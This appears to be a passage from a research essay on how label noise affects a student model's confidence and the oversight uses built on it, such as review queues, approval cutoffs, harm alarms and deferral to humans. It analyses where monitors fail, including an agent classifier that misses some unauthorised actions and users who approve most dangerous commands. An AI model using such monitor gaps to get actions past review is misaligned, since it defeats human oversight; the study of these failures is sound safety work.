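Most recent research on imperfect data for deferral concerns the human's answers and assumes the true labels are intact. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses as few as 20 examples of an expert's work to predict how that expert would answer. The method compares these answers with the true labels, which it needs for the whole training set. If the labels came from a supervisor, the method would learn when the expert agrees with the supervisor.

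*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses real annotators with "correlated, noisy labels" from CIFAR-10H, which contains many human answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. Here too the noise is in the experts' answers, and the method still needs a label to score them against.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) comes closer to the problem. It considers a human whose accuracy changes over time, for instance through fatigue, and a system that sees whether the human was right only when it defers a case. In one test, the researchers flip up to 30% of this feedback. For the annotator for whom feedback helped most, correct feedback added 0.36 percentage points of accuracy, and feedback with 30% flipped still added 0.27.

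When Mou and colleagues tested this robustness, they trained with true labels and the human's true record at every step, and added noise only afterwards. For the same annotator, the whole method gained 3.3 points over ordinary deferral, mostly from the pattern of fatigue it learned in training. The test does not show what would happen if the training labels were noisy too.

### Checking only the disagreements

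An overseer who can't rule out shared errors can measure the gap with trusted labels, and needs fewer of them than one might expect. When the student and the human agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the gap. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share d of some kind of case, and the human is right in a share w of those disagreements, then

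h − s = d(2w − 1).

In the first example, the student and the human might disagree on 20% of solutions, with the human right in 75% of the disagreements. The gap is then 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10. To measure it to within about 0.02, the overseer needs the human's answers on roughly 1,400 solutions, but an expert has to check only the 290 or so on which the human and the student disagree. The estimate doesn't use the supervisor's marks, so it isn't affected by their flip rates or by any errors that the supervisor shares with the human. The expert still has to be reliable on the disputed solutions, because an expert who shares the human's mistakes will mark the human right in disagreements where the student was right.

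## Whether real supervisors and students fit the assumptions

The results so far assume that supervisors' errors are symmetric or monotone, with flip rates below one half, and that the student's confidence equals the noisy posterior η̃. Real supervisors and students can break all of these assumptions.

### Human labels for photographs and surveys

Labels for photographs come fairly close to the assumptions. Zhu and colleagues estimated that in CIFAR-10N the right answer is usually still the most common label, even when 40% of the human labels are wrong. Having ten classes helps because, unlike with two, the right answer can be the most common label even when most annotators miss it, as long as their wrong answers are spread over several classes.

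There are exceptions even among photographs. Schmarje and colleagues show one that is officially labelled a cat, though only 4% of annotators gave it that label. Either the official label is right and the annotators' flip rate on that photograph is 0.96, or the label that researchers use as the truth is wrong.

Survey answers can be far from symmetric, as with the food stamp recipients who deny getting them.

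### Experts judging research proposals

Some judgements are much harder than naming an animal. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and in doing so they also measured how well human experts agree. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

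| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If two raters make independent, symmetric errors with constant flip rates f₁ and f₂, their agreement A satisfies

2A − 1 = (1 − 2f₁)(1 − 2f₂).

If both raters have the same flip rate, 53% agreement means that each picks the worse proposal 38% of the time. Agreement of 68% fits a flip rate of 20% for both, but it also fits a confident rater with a rate of 5% and others with a rate of 30%. Independent errors with rates below one half can't push expected agreement below 50%, so the 42% in the table doesn't fit them. It may be chance, since the 174 comparisons behind it overlap heavily.

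Some evidence suggests that experts make fewer errors on clearer cases, as boundary-consistent noise requires. Among confident judgements made after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. For proposals answering different research questions, it rose from 64% to 79%. But the first comparison leaves only about 18 pairs, and the rater being checked also decides which pairs count as clear. Among medium-confidence judgements, agreement on proposals for the same question rose only from 42% to 45%.

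Baig and colleagues also had an AI model classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More careful checking could remove these errors. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. When researchers want different things from a proposal, it is unclear whether the pair has a true label.

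### AI models judging research proposals

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%. The best, Fable 5, was narrowly above chance, and the other 18 were within two standard deviations of chance.

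These figures measure agreement with noisy labels. If the researchers' errors are independent and symmetric, with one flip rate for everyone, 77% agreement implies a flip rate of about 0.13, so the expert labels are right 87% of the time. If Fable 5's errors are also independent of theirs, it is right 64% of the time. Noise in the expert labels therefore explains little of the model's poor score. Even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the chosen answer, Fable 5 scored only 64%.

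The comparison with experts is less reliable. One researcher supplied the right answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model can lose points by failing to predict one person's preferences. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and on the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and 60 minutes discussing them, an average of only ten minutes per proposal. A reader commented on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* that this is too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models also had few resources.

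A model that scores poorly on this test isn't necessarily a poor judge of research in general. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem and drew conclusions from the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts by an estimated equivalent of 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments, though with only eight tasks the 95% confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37. Flip rates depend on both the supervisor and the task, so an overseer can't assume that a rate measured on one task holds for another.

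### What 92 pairs can show about flip rates

Even if the 92 pairs were independent, the margin of error on a score of 60% would be about 10 points. The pairs share 50 proposals, so the real margin is larger. The 19 models' scores average 52% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is roughly the spread that sampling error alone would produce if all the models were equally good and erred independently. If all 19 guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 probably has some ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning, but the ranking of the models means little. Measuring one model's flip rate to within 5 points would require about 370 independent pairs.

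Testing more pairs would not show whether a model's errors are random or consistent, which matters most for a student. Each pair gives one verdict per model, so a score of 60% could mean that the model errs at random 40% of the time on every pair, or that it always errs on the same 40% of pairs. With enough labels, a student could learn the right answer everywhere in the first case, but it would learn every error in the second. Fable 5 seems closer to the second case, since its stated probability changed by only about 4 points on average when it judged the same pair again. But even a 4-point change can reverse the verdict on pairs that it rates near 50%.

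The results also contain a group of cases on which most models are usually wrong. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same research question:

| Model | Different questions | Same question | Same question, with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Average of all 19 models | 54% | 33% | 47% |

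The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question, but the models focused on it anyway. According to Baig and colleagues, this consideration drove 42% of the models' written justifications when the proposals shared a question, compared with 5% when they didn't. A student trained on Fable 5's labels would learn the same preference, and more labels would make it more certain. The problem isn't visible in the overall score of 62%, which is a weighted average of 69% on one group and 31% on the other.

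Eighteen pairs are too few to prove that a model's flip rate exceeds one half. If a model gets 6 of 18 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 13% to 59%. Most of the models fail in the same way, which is stronger evidence of a shared bias, but all 19 judged the same 18 pairs, so their results are not independent. If a model's true accuracy on such pairs is one third, a test would need about 70 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the accuracy is below one half.

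Some model errors do fit the theory. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. If the order is shuffled before labelling and the student never sees it, a judge that always picks the first proposal is equally likely to give either label. Labelling each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias.

But TASTE can't show whether errors are symmetric. The two labels are "the first is better" and "the second is better", so shuffling the order makes the average error rates for the two labels equal, whatever mistakes the judge makes. For a task such as accepting or rejecting code, the overseer has to measure the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

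### Which number the student learns

Even a perfectly flexible student's confidence depends on how the supervisor turns its scores into labels. Suppose a supervisor model gives a solution a score of 0.7. If it uses that score as the label, or draws a label of 1 with probability 0.7, a student that imitates it perfectly also outputs 0.7. If it always rounds the score to 1, the noisy posterior is 1 and so is the student's output. Neither 0.7 nor 1 measures how often the supervisor is wrong about such solutions.

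A finite sample adds chance errors. If η̃ is 0.7 for some kind of solution and the student trains on five of them, there is a 17% chance that all five are marked 1. Large networks can also memorise individual labels. Given ten similar solutions, seven of them marked acceptable, a student that treats them as one kind predicts 0.7 for each, but one that can tell them apart can reduce its loss further by predicting almost 1 for the seven and almost 0 for the other three. It may then be overconfident about new solutions too.

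Stopping the training early has the opposite effect. Suppose a student starts at even odds on a case and would eventually reach a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1). If training stops halfway in log-odds, the odds are 3 to 1 and the confidence is 0.75. Students learn some kinds of case faster than others, so stopping early can also change how the cases rank by confidence. A case stopped at 0.75 on its way to 0.9 ranks below one that has already reached its final confidence of 0.8.

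### How the training loss changes confidence

Cross-entropy and squared loss both have their lowest expected value when the output equals η̃. The hinge loss of support vector machines doesn't. It penalises a score s by max(0, 1 − s) when the label is 1 and by max(0, 1 + s) when the label is 0. Between −1 and 1, the expected penalty is

1 + (1 − 2η̃)s,

which is lowest at s = 1 if η̃ is above one half and at s = −1 if it is below. A case with η̃ = 0.51 and one with η̃ = 0.99 therefore have the same ideal score. Under symmetric noise, this student still gives the likelier answer, but its score reveals neither η̃ nor the order of cases on the same side of one half. Knowing the flip rates wouldn't help, because there is no noisy posterior to correct.

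Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that raises the student's confidence in its own answers, to discourage it from copying the supervisor's mistakes. In a simple version, the student aims for a weighted average of the supervisor's label and its own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. With a weight of α on its own answer, the ideal output is

(1 − α)η̃ + α × (own answer).

If α is one half and the student currently answers 1, a noisy posterior of 0.70 becomes 0.85. The result can also depend on the student's initial answer. With η̃ = 0.40, a student that starts at 1 settles at 0.70, and one that starts at 0 settles at 0.20. Both are stable, so the same labels can lead to opposite answers. This helps if pretraining gave the student the right initial answer, but a reader who sees 0.70 can't tell whether it came from the labels or from that initial answer.

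### Calibration in weak-to-strong training

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to relate the student's calibration to the supervisor's. In their setting, the student learns to match the supervisor's stated probabilities. Let d be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two classes, their theorem says that the calibration errors of the student and the supervisor, both measured against true labels, differ by at most

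√(1 − e^(−d)).

This can't be right as stated. Suppose half of all solutions are acceptable and the supervisor rates every solution 0.50, which makes it perfectly calibrated. A student that rates the acceptable solutions 0.51 and the others 0.49 almost agrees with the supervisor, so the formula allows their calibration errors to differ by only 1.4 percentage points. But every solution the student rates 0.51 is acceptable and none it rates 0.49 is, so its calibration error is 49 points. Calibration depends on which solutions share a rating, and a tiny change in the ratings can separate solutions that used to share one.

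The same bound does hold for the average distance between a model's ratings and the clean posterior η. On any case, the student's distance from η differs from the supervisor's by at most the gap between their ratings, and a standard inequality limits the average gap to √(1 − e^(−d)). For example, if the supervisor always says 0.70 and the student 0.63, the limit is about 10 points. So a student that closely copies its supervisor's probabilities is about as far from η as the supervisor is. To get much closer, it has to depart from the supervisor's ratings, which its training penalizes. Yao and colleagues describe the same conflict for the student's overall loss.

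The experiments used a dataset of paired chat replies, where a model has to pick the less harmful reply in each pair. The dataset was split into three parts of 4,000 examples each: one for training the models on true labels, one for weak supervision and one for testing. The supervisors and students came from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Students became more accurate as their supervisors got larger, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. Larger students also tended to be worse calibrated.

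Yao and colleagues take the U-shape as support for their theorem, which it can't be if the theorem is false. It still shows that a supervisor can make a student more accurate while making the student's confidence less reliable. But the experiments measure calibration only against the dataset's labels, so they don't show whether the students' confidence matched the noisy posterior.

### Which errors a student inherits

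A student with limited capacity may fail to learn some of its supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for squared loss and linear learners, such as a linear layer trained on the outputs of a frozen network. Write the supervisor's label as the true value plus an error e. For a student that finds the best fit available to it,

student's error = A + average squared size of the part of e that the student can represent,

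where A is the error it would have made with true labels. It filters out the rest of e.

Suppose a supervisor's noisy posterior η̃ is 0.2 too high for programs with comments and 0.2 too low for programs without them. If the student has no feature for comments, and the two kinds are equally common among programs it can't tell apart, the errors cancel and the student's ratings are more accurate than η̃. If the supervisor instead rates Python programs 0.2 too high and the student can recognise Python, the student learns the whole error. A linear student that can represent η also learns the lenient supervisor's noise, because it can represent 0.3 + 0.6η just as well.

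The supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how good the student will be. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Unlimited unlabelled data can't settle the matter either. Suppose each case has three features u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. The supervisor labels each case 2u + z + v. The data look the same whether the true value is u/2 + v or the negative of that:

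| True value | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its supervisor in the first world and better in the second. Comparing several supervisors doesn't solve this, because their disagreements reveal only the errors they don't share.

A few trusted labels can help a lot, because an overseer choosing the best weights for m supervisors needs to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student uses. The overseer has fewer quantities to estimate if it knows how the supervisors were trained. These results don't cover fine-tuning a whole network or training with cross-entropy, which is how most language models learn from weak labels.

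### Whether pretraining can supply the missing information

A pretrained student may have information about the task that the supervisor lacks, such as how to recognise a bug that the supervisor always misses. To combine this information with the supervisor's marks, the student still needs the flip rates. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to a solution being acceptable, and the supervisor marks the solution 0. If the supervisor errs 20% of the time on both kinds of solution, the probability falls to 0.69. If the error rate is only 5%, it falls to 0.32, and the student should change its answer.

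*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies an optimistic case, assuming that a pretrained model already contains several "concepts", or ways of answering, including the right one, and that the weak labels only have to show which concept applies. For code review, the concepts could be different standards for what counts as acceptable. The paper analyses two common methods. Weak training fits the model to the weak labels. Label refinement puts some weak labels in the model's prompt and has the model write better ones.

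Neither method reaches the right answer in general, even with unlimited data. Weak training inherits the bias in the weak labels. With refinement, the model infers the concept from imperfect examples and usually leaves some probability on wrong concepts. For example, suppose a solution has a 0.95 chance of being acceptable under the right standard and a 0.50 chance under another. If the examples leave the model 80% sure of the right standard, its new labels are positive with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. This is a new noise equation in which confusion between standards replaces the flip rates.

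Somerstep and colleagues also describe a deconvolution procedure that does recover the right answer as the amount of data grows, so pretrained knowledge and weak labels can together contain enough information. But they call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It also assumes that the pretrained model answers correctly once it has the right concept. If the model and the supervisor learned the same misconception from similar texts, all of the concepts may be wrong.

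### Checking the student without trusted labels

An overseer can test part of this with the supervisor's marks alone. If the student's confidence equals η̃, then in a sample the student didn't train on, the supervisor should give a mark of 1 to about 70% of the solutions that the student rates 0.70. The overseer can repeat the test for each language or type of problem, so that errors in opposite directions are less likely to cancel.

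But a failed test has two possible explanations. Suppose the student rates a group of solutions 0.95 and the supervisor passes only 70% of them. The student may be overconfident, perhaps because it memorised labels or trained with a loss that raises confidence. Or pretraining may have made its rating accurate, in which case a symmetric flip rate of 0.28 would explain the supervisor's marks. Recalibrating the student to those marks would correct its ratings in the first case but make them less accurate in the second.

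A small number of trusted labels can settle whether the supervisor or the student is right. If the supervisor's marks are accurate, an expert who checks 30 of these solutions should find about 21 acceptable, and if the student is right, 28 or 29. Asking other pretrained models doesn't settle the question, because they learned from much of the same text and may share the student's errors.

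## Which oversight uses of a student's confidence fail

An overseer can use the same confidence ratings for several jobs, and label noise affects each one differently. A use becomes wasteful when people have to read outputs that didn't need checking, and unsafe when bad outputs get through unread. Waste is easier to notice because outputs pile up waiting for review. Nobody reads the outputs that an unsafe rule lets through, so that failure can last much longer.

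The table assumes that the student has learned η̃ exactly. The fourth column describes what happens when the assumption in the third column is false or the overseer lacks the information mentioned there.

| Use | What the overseer needs to know | Weakest noise assumption that supplies it | If it fails | Trusted labels that repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the likelier verdict | which side of one half η is on | one-half condition | verdicts lean towards the supervisor's favoured label: unsafe if that is "acceptable", otherwise wasteful | outputs rated near one half, and known bad ones |
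| Fill a review queue of fixed size | which outputs have the lowest η | no output in the queue swaps places with one outside it (monotone noise guarantees this) | good outputs that are hard to judge displace bad ones: unsafe and wasteful | a sample of each kind of output |
| Approve automatically above 0.95 | which outputs have η above 0.95 | monotone noise, with a known rating for η = 0.95 | symmetric noise: too few approvals, wasteful; missed bad outputs: too many, unsafe | outputs rated near the cutoff |
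| Raise an alarm at a 0.05 chance of harm | which outputs have at least that chance | monotone noise, with a known rating for a 0.05 chance | symmetric noise: too many alarms, wasteful; missed harms: too few, unsafe | outputs that raised no alarm, and known harmful ones |
| Send uncertain cases to a human, at no charge | whether the human is right more often than the student | symmetric noise, with supervisor errors independent of the human's | shared errors make the human look too reliable: unsafe | outputs on which student and human disagree |
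| Report the error rate of approved cases | the share of them that are bad | known average flip rates among approved outputs | symmetric noise: rate too high, wasteful; missed bad outputs: rate too low, unsafe | a random sample of approved outputs |
| Choose labels for the next model | which labels are most likely to be right | noise that keeps the order of confidence | the next model learns the supervisor's consistent errors: unsafe | labelled examples of the same task |

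### Choosing the likelier verdict

Picking the likelier of two verdicts requires the least from the labels, but even this can fail if the supervisor is careless. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions that each included one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected that command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

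If an overseer used such approvals as training labels, the flip rate for dangerous commands would be 86%, so a student that could recognise these commands would learn to call them safe. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

Testing with twenty commands known to be dangerous would be enough to reveal the problem. A supervisor who generally catches at least half of dangerous commands would reject five or fewer of the twenty at most about 2% of the time, while these testers would reject about three on average.

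### A queue and a cutoff for 10,000 outputs

Suppose the student has rated 10,000 outputs. The overseer wants to approve an output unread only if it has at least a 0.95 chance of being acceptable, and the reviewers have time to read 3,000. They catch every bad output they read. The table gives the student's ratings under two supervisors. The first flips 10% of all labels at random, and the second passes 40% of bad outputs but never rejects a good one.

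| Outputs | Clean posterior | Bad outputs | Rating with 10% random flips | Rating with 40% of bad outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 160 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 400 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

With random flips, a fixed cutoff of 0.95 approves nothing, because no rating reaches it. That leaves all 10,000 outputs for human reviewers, who can read only 3,000. With the second supervisor, the same cutoff approves 7,000 outputs, because the second group's exact rating is 0.952. That group contains 160 bad outputs and falls short of the overseer's standard.

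Under both supervisors, a review queue of the 3,000 lowest-rated outputs contains the last two groups. Reviewers catch 1,100 of the 1,310 bad outputs and miss the 210 among the 7,000 that nobody reads. Reviewing any other 3,000 outputs would not catch more bad ones on average.

The overseer can't tell from the queue whether 3,000 reviews are enough. An overseer who knew the flip rates would use a cutoff of 0.86 for the first supervisor and 0.97 for the second. Either cutoff would approve only the best 5,000 outputs and leave 5,000 to read, 2,000 more than the reviewers can manage. The overseer would then have to find more reviewers, hold some outputs back or accept a lower standard.

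This matters more when the next batch is worse. Suppose the four groups now contain 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 3,000 outputs. The queue still lets 7,000 through unread, and 970 of them are bad. The corrected cutoff approves 1,000, of which 10 are bad, and the other 9,000 wait.

The queue itself fails when the noise changes the order of outputs. If 2,000 of the best outputs in the first batch are in a programming language that the random-flip supervisor reads poorly, and it flips 40% of their labels, their rating falls to 0.60. That is below the third group's 0.74, so the queue now contains these 2,000 outputs and the 1,000 worst. The reviewers catch 720 bad outputs and miss 590.

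The noise is still symmetric, so the uncorrected cutoff of 0.95 remains safe and still approves nothing. Flip rates that vary between kinds of output can therefore make the queue unsafe while the cutoff is merely wasteful. An expert could detect the problem by checking 100 outputs rated 0.60 and 100 rated 0.74. About one output in the first sample would be bad, compared with about 20 in the second.

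### Approving automatically above a set confidence

Systems that use model judges already apply confidence cutoffs to decide which verdicts to accept. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) studies JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability without any explanation. JEV costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6, a much stronger judge. The paper's system accepts JEV's verdict on which of two responses is better if JEV's confidence is high enough, and otherwise asks GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, this system passed 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

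The same confidence can correspond to different error rates on different tasks. At a confidence of 0.9 or higher, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of pairs from RewardBench, a test of ordinary preferences, but on 5.7% of pairs from JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objective answers. At that confidence, it was wrong on 7.9% of pairs where the worse answer was more elaborately written. An overseer who chose a cutoff using RewardBench would accept more errors than expected on the other tasks.

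*JEV-as-a-Judge* remedies this by setting the cutoff with about 100 trusted labels from the task at hand. Choosing the cutoff by a lower confidence bound on accuracy, instead of the best estimate, reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. In a live test on two new tasks, JEV alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. With cutoffs chosen this way, JEV passed 74% of pairs to GPT-6, and the combined judgments matched GPT-6's accuracy. Most of the saving disappeared, as it should when the cheap judge is much worse.

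A confidence cutoff also works only if more confident verdicts are right more often, which can fail when a judge chooses among many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared agreement with humans at 20 confidence cutoffs. When one judge chose among five summaries, the stricter of two cutoffs gave lower agreement in 14% of comparisons. With 20 summaries, this rose to 34%. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence carries no information.

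They restore the order by first cutting the candidates to a shortlist. The judge then picks its first choice from the shortlist if that choice leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise abstains. If the shortlist contains the human's choice 95% of the time and the judge picks correctly from it 95% of the time, agreement is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The guarantee depends on human-labelled calibration examples and covers only agreement with those labels.

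### Raising an alarm at a small probability of harm

An alarm can catch a dangerous command even when the verdict the student rates more likely is wrong. If the 1,053 testers never rejected safe commands, a student trained on their decisions would give a certainly dangerous command a 0.14 probability of being dangerous. Its verdict would be "safe", but an alarm set at 0.05 would still go off. But the alarm would miss a command with a 30% chance of being dangerous, because the student would rate it 0.04.

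To correct the alarm, the overseer needs to know how often the supervisor misses real harms, and trusted examples of those are scarce. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a prompted model that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests on 10,000 real actions and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised:

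| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first check, told to block when in doubt | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages, with careful reasoning about whatever the first check blocks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many unauthorised actions. The false-alarm rate is fairly precise, but with only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

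Random checks would be a slow way to collect more examples of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, an expert would have to check about 52,000 to find 52. It takes less work to collect known harmful cases and see how the supervisor marks them, provided that the cases resemble the harms the alarm is meant to catch.

### Sending uncertain cases to a human

Passing a case to a human helps only if the human is more likely to be right about that case. In the study with 1,053 testers, the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that it allowed. Yet after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users may pay more attention by then. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of ordinary permission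 requests.

People did help in the fact-checking study described earlier, *Human-AI Complementarity*. On the 280 items where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving the human raters search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

The result has not carried over well to other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined GPT-5-mini with lay raters on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. They used 634 labelled items to set the confidence cutoffs. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to detect reliably. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

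Xu and colleagues also looked at the tenth or fifth of items in each dataset on which the AI was least confident, as a review queue of fixed size would. The AI was right on only 37.7% of these, so they were hard cases, but unassisted people did even worse, at 28.4%. A correct ranking by the student's confidence is therefore enough to find its weakest answers, but not to decide who should answer instead.

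Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, repeated the attempt with 3,957 safety-relevant items. The AI was right on 65.3% and groups of three raters on 62.5%. The raters were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the items, so choosing perfectly between them would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration and raters. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the AI or the raters alone, whichever was more accurate.

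Better calibration didn't solve the problem. Rescaling can correct an overconfident 0.95 to 0.80, but it can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same confidence. Wrong answers given with high confidence also never reach the human, because only low-confidence answers are sent for review.

These studies used reference answers that the researchers considered reliable, so label noise doesn't explain the poor results. Noisy labels would add a difficulty, because learning to defer from them also requires the human's errors to be independent of the supervisor's. Showing people a model's suggestions can destroy that independence. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw a model's three most likely answers were right on 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. The comparison wasn't randomised, but an overseer who wants to use human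 answers as a check on the model should collect them without help.

### Reporting the error rate of approved cases

In the 10,000-output example, 3% of the 7,000 unread outputs are bad. The supervisor with random flips would reject 12.4% of the 7,000, while the supervisor who passes 40% of bad outputs would reject 1.8%. An overseer who reported these figures as error rates would overstate the true rate in the first case and understate it in the second. An expert who checked a random 300 of the 7,000 would find about nine bad outputs, whichever supervisor had supplied the marks.

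Errors in published benchmark labels can have a similar effect. *JEV-as-a-Judge* includes a human check of 240 answers from HaluEval, a test of whether answers agree with the supplied evidence:

| Judge | Errors according to the original labels | Errors after human correction |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-6 | 32 | 4 |

The original labels overstated JEV's error rate threefold and GPT-6's eightfold, which made JEV, the worse judge, look slightly better than GPT-6. The corrected counts may be too low, because the human checked only the answers that at least one judge appeared to get wrong, plus a few controls, and so would have missed most cases where both judges agreed with a wrong label. Estimating how many were missed requires a random sample that includes answers both judges appeared to get right.

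### Choosing labels for the next model

An overseer can also let a model label new examples and train the next model only on the labels most likely to be right. This filtering matters most for consistent errors, because random errors average out. But a student trained on the supervisor's marks is confident about consistent errors too. Two recent methods therefore use trusted labels to learn when a model is wrong.

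In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) ask whether the strong model needs the weak model's label at all. They have the strong model answer school science questions from the ARC dataset, check its answers against the known ones, and train a classifier to predict which questions the model gets right. On a new task, the strong model trains on its own answer if the classifier gives it more than a 0.8 chance of knowing the answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak model's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

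They tested this with a weak model of 1.8 billion parameters and a strong one of 14 billion. The figures are shares of the performance gap recovered:

| Task | Weak labels only | Weak labels, plus training on ARC | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 44.8% | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 17.6% | 33.1% | 40.7% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 21.2% | 29.7% | 44.6% |

The middle column shows the results when the classifier is trained but not used to choose labels. On the first two tasks, this achieves at least two thirds of the gain, so much of the benefit there may come from training the strong model on ARC's trusted answers, and less from choosing labels by confidence.

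The classifier also doesn't transfer to every task. Lang and colleagues measured how well it ranked questions the strong model could answer above ones it couldn't, on a scale where 50% is chance. Trained on ARC, it scored 89% on SciQ but 48% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. That is no better than chance, so a cutoff of 0.8 is useless there. When trained on GSM8K itself, the classifier scored 69% on it.

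Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the weak model's labels instead. A small network takes the weak model's internal activations at the end of its answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The network is trained on one labelled dataset and then scores answers on another dataset of the same format. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers. On five multiple-choice tests, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with filtered weak labels and 81.2% with correct labels.

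Results on chess puzzles varied more. One 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with the dataset's own solutions, while a student from another model family scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with the dataset's solutions. The filter also favoured easier puzzles. A similar filter on code could leave the next model with few examples of the difficult programs where an overseer most needs its judgement.

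Keeping a fixed number of the best-scoring labels requires only a correct order. To limit the share of wrong labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small trusted sample from the target task. If n examples in the sample score above a cutoff, an upper bound on the share of wrong labels above that cutoff is

observed share + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. They choose the lowest cutoff whose bound meets the target. For a target of 10%, their procedure chose a cutoff of 0.895 and kept 16.1% of the labels. With δ = 0.05, the formula needs 150 trusted examples above the cutoff even if none of them is wrong. Trying many cutoffs without a correction also makes the true chance of failure higher than δ.

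The overseer can't replace this sample with more labels from the supervisor, because the supervisor's errors would count as wrong labels, as they do in selective prediction.
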